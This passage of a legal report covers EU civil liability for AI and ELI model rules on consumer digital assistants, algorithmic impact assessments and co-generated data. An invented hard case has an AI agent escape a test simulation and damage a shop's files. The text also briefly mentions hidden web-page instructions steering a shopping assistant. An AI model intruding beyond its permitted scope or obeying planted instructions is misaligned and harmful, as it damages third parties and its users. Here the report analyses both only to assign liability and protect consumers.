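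The dog that escapes through the garden gate shows how this differs from the presumption in the 2022 Response. Under a presumption of carelessness, the visitor proves that the dog bit her and the owner has to prove proper care. Under the Commission's approach, she would have to prove that the owner had broken a legal duty to keep the latch in repair. The court would then presume that the dog got out because of the broken latch. This helps a victim who can identify a breach but cannot trace its effects through the software. It does little for victims who cannot identify any breach, the group that most concerned Koch and colleagues. The Commission chose this approach because it feared that a full reversal of the burden of proof would hamper innovation and discourage firms from using AI.

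ELI does not appear to have commented separately on this proposal. Its *ELI Provides Feedback on the European Commission's Proposal* (2022) mentions both of the Commission's drafts, but the feedback it announces concerns only product liability.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US Vice President, JD Vance, had just criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. It suggests American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's legislative history, *AI liability directive*, records that in May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee also called the directive premature and unnecessary and wanted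 Parliament to reject it. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

Supporters and opponents of the directive both said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of national rules. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules. SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025* reports that Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in Parliament, said withdrawing it would leave 27 different systems and a "Wild West approach". Virkkunen was partly right, since the proposal let each country define fault and keep rules that favoured victims more. But it would have set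 common minimum rules on evidence and causation, and fault-based claims now have no such rules designed for AI.

### The case for strict liability

Eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal, Parliament published a study that criticised both the proposal and the decision to drop it. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, argues that the EU should make a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system. The operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits from it economically. It would compensate the victim, who would not have to find out which of several firms had made a mistake. The operator would also insure the risk, spread the cost through its prices and recover money from other firms where they were responsible. The study expresses Bertolini's opinion, not Parliament's.

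Bertolini considers the Commission's presumption too narrow to justify its complexity. A claimant still has to prove that the AI's output caused the damage, which can be difficult when people and software share a task. A defendant can also delay the case by resisting disclosure, and even if it disobeys a disclosure order, the court presumes only fault. Bertolini ranks withdrawing the proposal above keeping it unchanged, because a bad directive could block a better one. The study's second-best option is a specific fault-based rule for high-risk systems.

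Bertolini disagrees with Koch and colleagues mainly about what justifies strict liability. In their 2022 Response, Koch and colleagues require a special danger, whereas Bertolini thinks it is enough that the operator profits from the system and can manage the cost. Wendehorst, who signed the Response, accepted a further reason in her own chapter, where she writes that legislators also impose strict liability when fault or a defect would be so hard to prove that victims would be massively under-compensated. This reason fits opaque software well and weakens the argument that strict liability must wait until AI is inherently dangerous.

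Bertolini's approach is most convincing for accidents such as a flood or a collision, which are plainly unwanted. It is harder to apply to a high-risk system that rejects job applicants. Rejection is a normal result of recruitment, so a court still has to decide whether a particular rejection was wrongful. Koch and colleagues would leave such cases to separate rules.

Cursi also prefers strict liability, and her model is the Roman rule on things thrown or poured from a building into the street. The occupier was liable no matter who had thrown them, because people needed to be able to walk past safely. Roman jurists explained this liability as a failure to supervise, but they did not let the occupier escape it by proving proper supervision. Some writers instead compare intelligent machines with Roman slaves, whom the law treated as both persons and things. Cursi rejects this comparison because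 a master's liability for a wrong depended on whether the slave had acted intentionally or carelessly, and a machine does neither.

According to Cursi, the French jurist Pothier later turned this into a presumption that the defendant could rebut, which weakened protection for victims. On this account, the presumption in the 2022 Response belongs to the later tradition. Her history shows that lawyers can use the language of carelessness for a rule that is strict in practice, but it does not prove that strict liability is the better policy for AI.

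### A hard case: an AI agent leaves its test

Suppose a developer runs a security test on an AI agent. The agent's instructions describe the test as a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected the agent to the internet. The agent enters the systems of a small online shop in the EU and damages order files. The site goes offline for three days, and the shop pays specialists to investigate.

The case is invented, and the analysis of how the rules apply to it is this report's, not Pichonnaz's or ELI's. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs would govern the claim.

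| Rule | What the shop must prove | What the developer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 directive | It has no claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons | No answer needed |
| Fault liability | The agent caused the damage, and the developer prepared or supervised the test carelessly | The error was not careless, or did not cause the damage |
| Presumption in the 2022 Response | The agent caused the damage | It took all the care one could reasonably expect |
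| Human-helper rule | The agent caused the damage and performed worse than a competent human tester would have | Any defence that national law gives an employer |
| AI Liability Directive proposal | The developer breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, the breach probably influenced the agent, and the agent caused the damage | The breach did not lead to the intrusion |
| Bertolini's strict liability | The system was high-risk, the developer was its operator, and the system caused the damage | Proof of care does not help |

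Fault liability works better here than in many AI cases because there is an identifiable human error. The shop would still have to show that the misconfiguration was careless, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Under a presumption, the developer would have to explain how it had isolated and monitored the agent. But if the developer had already published an account of its mistake, a court might refuse to apply the presumption on the ground that the shop could prove fault without much difficulty.

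The comparison with animals also works unusually well because the developer both trained the agent and was running it when it escaped, so there is no need to choose between a trainer and a keeper. Under the human-helper rule, the shop could argue that a competent human tester would have stopped after noticing that the systems were real.

The Commission's proposal would have added little. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and the AI Act generally does not apply to testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions, so the shop might not have been able to use the rule to obtain the agent's logs. The presumption of causation would have linked the misconfiguration to the intrusion, which is probably the easiest part of this case to prove. Bertolini's rule would help much more, but only if the law classed the agent as high-risk.

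Some of the shop's losses might remain uncovered even if it proved everything in the table. Wendehorst argues that the law should treat the deletion of files in the cloud like the destruction of a hard disk, but notes that this is still disputed in national law. If a court does not treat the damaged files as property, the lost sales are pure economic loss. Most legal systems compensate such loss outside contract only if there is an additional factor, such as fraud or other illegal conduct. Hacking is a crime, but usually only if it is intentional, and the developer meant the agent to stay inside a simulation.

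If the agent had looked around without changing anything, the shop's main loss would be the specialists' bill, which it might not be able to recover in some countries. Customers whose data the agent had seen might have claims under data protection law, but these would not cover the shop's losses. The presumption in the 2022 Response would not change this, because Koch and colleagues left the definition of compensable damage to national law. They feared that special categories of loss for AI would disrupt the rest of each country's liability law.

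## AI in contracts, public decisions and data

AI can also raise legal problems without causing an accident. It may order goods for someone, help an authority decide who receives a benefit, or learn from data its users produced. ELI has published rules on each of these uses. Pichonnaz reviewed the rules on contracts, though he drafted none of the rules himself, and he has written separately about AI, consumers and courts.

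### A fridge that buys food

In "Un contrat? Adressez-vous à mon assistant IA!" ("A contract? Ask my AI assistant!"), published in the 2023 AI issue (*Künstliche Intelligenz*) of the University of Fribourg magazine *universitas*, Pichonnaz imagines a smart fridge that orders groceries. Its owner trains it for some weeks or months by showing it what she stores and eats, telling it about parties and holidays, and supervising its orders. After that it orders and pays on its own, adding champagne, for example, when there is a birthday.

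Under Swiss law a contract requires the parties to express matching intentions. Pichonnaz sees little difficulty with older share-trading programs, because a person has set the rules they follow. When a fridge uses machine learning to order from suppliers, nobody has decided on the particular purchase. He still concludes that European legal systems will have to find some way to treat the fridge's contracts as its owner's. By buying the fridge, training it and letting it act alone, the owner agrees to its dealings with suppliers and accepts the risk. He leaves open whether lawyers should call the fridge a representative, a helper or a tool.

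Such consent has to be informed, so Pichonnaz wants legislators or courts to specify what the seller must tell her about how the fridge works and what could go wrong. He considers it unrealistic to make her approve every order, since she bought the fridge to avoid this. But she might have a right to object if the fridge significantly changed what it bought, though somebody would still have to define a significant change. For example, the fridge might start buying only low-fat butter because data from her smart watch indicated that she should eat less fat.

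### ELI's project on algorithmic contracts

ELI was already working on these questions in its project on digital assistants for consumer contracts, which ran from March 2022 to February 2025. The reporters were Christoph Busch, Marie Jull Sørensen, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, joined until October 2023 by Dariusz Szostek. *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* lists Pichonnaz as one of the project's three assessors. Bertolini, who later argued for strict liability in his study for Parliament, was on the project team.

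The reporters first examined whether existing directives would still work if many consumers used digital assistants, which they define as algorithmic systems that take predefined steps towards negotiating, concluding or performing a contract. In the European Law Institute's interim report *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), they concluded that the directives were almost ready and mostly needed minor adjustments. They admitted that they had no robust market data and could point only to early versions of such assistants, such as Auto-GPT.

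The final model rules contain 25 articles with comments. ELI's members adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). ELI had promised in the interim report to include rules for contracts between businesses too, but the final rules cover only consumer contracts.

### Whose purchase it is

If the fridge orders salmon from an online fishmonger, ELI distinguishes the owner's contract for the fridge and its software from her contract for the salmon. In its interim report, ELI treats everything the fridge does towards the fishmonger as the owner's act, although it does not regard the fridge as her agent in the legal sense.

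She therefore remains a consumer, even if the fridge compares prices far better than she could. The Court of Justice held in *Costea* (2015) that a person's actual knowledge does not affect this status. The fishmonger must still give her the information the law requires. If the fishmonger omits a fact and the fridge finds it elsewhere, she may have no claim for compensation, because the omission did not affect the purchase, but authorities could still penalise the fishmonger. Facts the fridge finds itself count as known to her only if she can see them too, for instance in a log.

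Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2022), in *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*, had already set out more general rules. Several of her twelve principles, which Rodríguez de las Heras (2025) listed again in a later presentation, apply to the salmon:

- The law should not reject a decision merely because it is automated.
- The law should attribute each automated decision to someone, and the operator of the system should bear its risks.
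- People should know that they are dealing with an automated system.
- Decisions should be traceable and come with reasons.
- Automation should not limit anyone's rights or access to a court, and a human should review significant decisions.

For a fridge, "operator" could mean the owner who switched it on or the company that runs its software. The later project is more precise. The owner is normally bound to the fishmonger, and the company that supplied the assistant is responsible to the owner for how well it works.

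### What the owner must be able to control

According to the interim report, binding the owner is justified only if she keeps ultimate control. Every assistant sold to consumers should therefore let its user stop or approve a contract before it becomes binding, set and review purchasing criteria, and pause or switch off the assistant. Like Pichonnaz, the reporters prefer a right to object. The fridge could message the owner's phone and wait briefly before completing the order.

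They see less need for an extra cancellation period after the purchase, because consumers can already withdraw from many online purchases. But the right of withdrawal does not cover food that spoils quickly, so with fresh salmon the message may be the consumer's only chance to stop the purchase. The 2025 model rules keep this approach. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 6 requires suppliers to provide for confirmation or objection, or to let consumers opt out entirely.

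Other companies can undermine a consumer's control over her AI assistant. If her fridge orders fish, for example, a fishmonger might block automated customers. The interim report would forbid this without a good reason, such as protecting a website from overload. In return, the assistant should identify itself as an AI assistant. A web page might also contain hidden instructions that make the fridge choose the most expensive fish. ELI would extend consumers' existing protection against manipulation to their assistants.

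The fridge's manufacturer might also earn a commission from the fishmonger. The reporters considered requiring assistants to serve only the consumer, but thought it more workable to require clear disclosure of the conflict. Disclosure is a fairly weak safeguard for someone who bought the fridge to avoid studying each order. Articles 12 and 15 of the model rules deal with conflicts of interest, and also require suppliers to warn users if they learn that a trader is problematic.

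### If the fridge buys the wrong thing

If the fridge orders twelve kilos of salmon instead of one, the owner has to pay the fishmonger under the interim report, unless national law on mistakes releases her. She can then turn to the shop that sold her the fridge and argue that the fridge does not work as she could reasonably expect. The shop is responsible even if another company supplied the software.

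The shop might answer that occasional strange behaviour is normal for AI products. The reporters reply that if so, the supplier should have built in monitoring and an emergency brake. Even if the owner wins this argument, under the EU directives she is mainly entitled to a repair, a replacement, a lower price or a refund for the fridge. These remedies may prevent the next mistaken order, but they do not cover the cost of the salmon. Compensation depends on national law, so ELI proposed an EU right to damages, at least for losses caused by faulty assistants. The EU rules on package holidays already include such a right.

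Article 22 of the model rules also protects her, because it limits the attribution of a purchase to the consumer if the assistant departs from what she could reasonably expect. She may therefore not have to pay for the twelve kilos at all. The fishmonger, who has done nothing wrong, could be left with the fish, although the model rules also contain a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties.

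Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the June 2025 webinar. She also thought some of the liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the legal certainty the rules offer but warned that some of them were too rigid and could discourage innovation. But the supplier can usually do more than the consumer or the trader to prevent a malfunction, which is a good reason to make it bear the final loss.

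Gradual errors are harder to judge than one-off errors such as a misplaced decimal point. The interim report gives the example of a consumer who buys presents for friends. Her assistant takes them to reflect her own taste, and each unwanted purchase she fails to stop makes its picture of her less accurate. The reporters found it far from clear that such an assistant is defective. It is also hard to say when its purchases would depart from her reasonable expectations under Article 22.

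The European Law Institute (ELI) is now drafting standard contract terms on digital assistants with UNCITRAL, the UN body for international trade law. The project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, is due to end in March 2027 and includes contracts between businesses. Twigg-Flesner's *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* recommends the 2025 rules as a template for the United Kingdom. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could adopt some of them. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, recommends that this act fill gaps and simplify existing rules. That approach would suit the small amendments in ELI's interim report better than a separate set of 25 articles.

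### Pichonnaz on consumer information and judges

ELI's rules on assistants leave traders' duties to inform consumers in place, but Pichonnaz wants to reduce these duties. In *Increasing Competitiveness through a Revised Information Model*, ELI's response on the EU's consumer agenda, Pichonnaz and Wiewiórowska-Domagalska (2025) point out that the Consumer Rights Directive alone contains more than 20 information requirements. Consumers often ignore the information, and those who read it usually cannot negotiate the terms.

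Pichonnaz and Wiewiórowska-Domagalska propose giving consumers information in three stages. Before the contract, consumers would learn the essentials and the main risks, partly through pictograms. They would receive more information when something changes, such as the terms of the contract. When they need to enforce a right, they would get detailed instructions that make this easy. A chatbot could send these instructions automatically, much as airlines already email passengers a link for claiming compensation after a delay.

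The proposal makes good sense for human readers but is less clearly right for consumers with digital assistants, since software can easily process twenty items of information. In its interim report, ELI noted that assistants might one day require a different approach to information, but considered the technology of 2023 too unreliable to justify changing the law.

Pichonnaz also wrote about the future of consumer protection in the concluding chapter of a 2023 book on AI governance in the EU. His publication list gives only the chapter's title and place of publication, which do not show his position.

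In October 2024 Pichonnaz gave a public lecture in Fribourg on whether AI would assist judges or replace them. The abstract, in the University of Fribourg's *AI as assistant to judges or their future substitute?* (2024), includes the question of whether the AI Act will prevent disruptive effects on the judiciary, but gives no answer.

In their 2025 response, Pichonnaz and Wiewiórowska-Domagalska support using AI to summarise documents or give initial advice, but see serious problems for fundamental rights in letting it decide cases in place of a court. They would use AI for small claims, flight compensation and large groups of similar cases. In Germany, for example, a pilot program called OLGA helps judges sort appeals in cases against car manufacturers. Poland, which has more than 500,000 disputes between consumers and banks over loans in Swiss francs, was about to test an assistant for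 these cases.

They can imagine fully automating the calculation of costs and the sums that the parties owe each other. They also insist on meaningful human oversight in every case, but do not explain how a judge who receives thousands of nearly identical drafts would keep that oversight meaningful.

### Assessing software before an authority uses it

Public authorities also use software to prepare decisions, and the people affected cannot choose a different authority. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* would require an authority to examine such a system before using it. The Institute's Council approved the draft on 22 January 2022 (*Council Decision CD 2022/2*).

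The rules cover any computational process that makes a decision or helps a person make one. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the drafters avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because people often disagree about whether a system uses AI, and conventional software can be risky too. If a city wants a program that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks, the rules apply even if an official makes every final decision.

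1. **Screening.** The rules work with one list of systems that always need an assessment and another of systems that never do. For a system on neither list, the authority estimates the risk with a questionnaire. Each country can set its own priorities.
2. **Report.** The city describes the program and its purpose and assesses how well it works. It also examines the effects on individual rights, democracy, society and the environment, sets out how it will limit the risks, and explains why using the program is lawful.
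3. **Expert review.** If the program is high-risk, a board of independent experts examines the report. A supervisory authority oversees the process.
4. **Public participation.** For a high-risk program, residents can comment before the city completes the assessment and starts using it.

Schneider (2022), in *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, presents this as a balance between spreading AI in public administration and managing its risks. The screening matters a great deal because an authority that wants to use a program has a reason to rate its risk as low, and a low rating spares it scrutiny by experts and the public. The Polish Prime Minister's office initiated a translation of the rules, according to the European Law Institute's *AI and Public Administration* (2022).

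Article 27 of the AI Act requires a similar but narrower assessment. Public bodies and some private companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority. The Act does not require an independent expert review or a public consultation, and it does not cover software outside its definition of AI.

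Neither assessment explains why the program selected a particular resident's claim. To find out, the resident would need rules like those Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell proposed on reasons, traceability and human review.

### Data that several people helped to produce

The smart fridge also records what a household eats. Its owner produces this data by using the fridge, the manufacturer designed the sensors, and a software company may hold the records. Neil Cohen and Wendehorst drafted *Principles for a Data Economy* (2021) for ELI and the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body that writes model rules in the United States. The *Principles* offer a way to divide rights in the data among all three parties instead of naming a single owner, because many people can use the same data at once.

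The Principles call such data "co-generated". A person may have contributed by being the subject of the data, by carrying out the activity that produced it, by collecting it in a way that created something new, or by developing the device or program that recorded it. Whether a contributor has a right against the company that controls the data also depends on the size of their contribution, the strength of their reasons, the interests of the company and others in refusing, the imbalance of bargaining power, and the public interest.

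The fridge's owner might have four kinds of right. She might get access to the data, for example to have the fridge repaired or to move to another service. She might have errors corrected, or require the company to stop a use that harms her and that she could not have expected when she contributed. She might get a share of the profits only in exceptional cases, generally when her contribution was unusually valuable or costly, the profits are exceptionally high, and she was unable to bargain for payment at the time.

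The Principles do not create a special right over AI training data, so what follows is inference. If the company trained a shopping model on the records of many households, the owner could reasonably ask for her own records but would not be entitled to the model. She could object to the training if it was likely to cause her significant harm and had little to do with running her fridge. She would probably not receive a share of the profits, because the company could easily replace one household's data with another's. A business that had supplied a rare and expensive dataset without a chance to negotiate would have a better claim.

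The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products an enforceable right to much of the data they generate. This right generally does not cover information that a company derives from that data through further investment, which makes a claim to a trained model even harder.

Pichonnaz wrote a 2021 article on a related subject, exclusive control of digital data. Control matters even when nobody owns the data, because the only company holding a fridge's records can refuse to share them until a court or statute requires it to.
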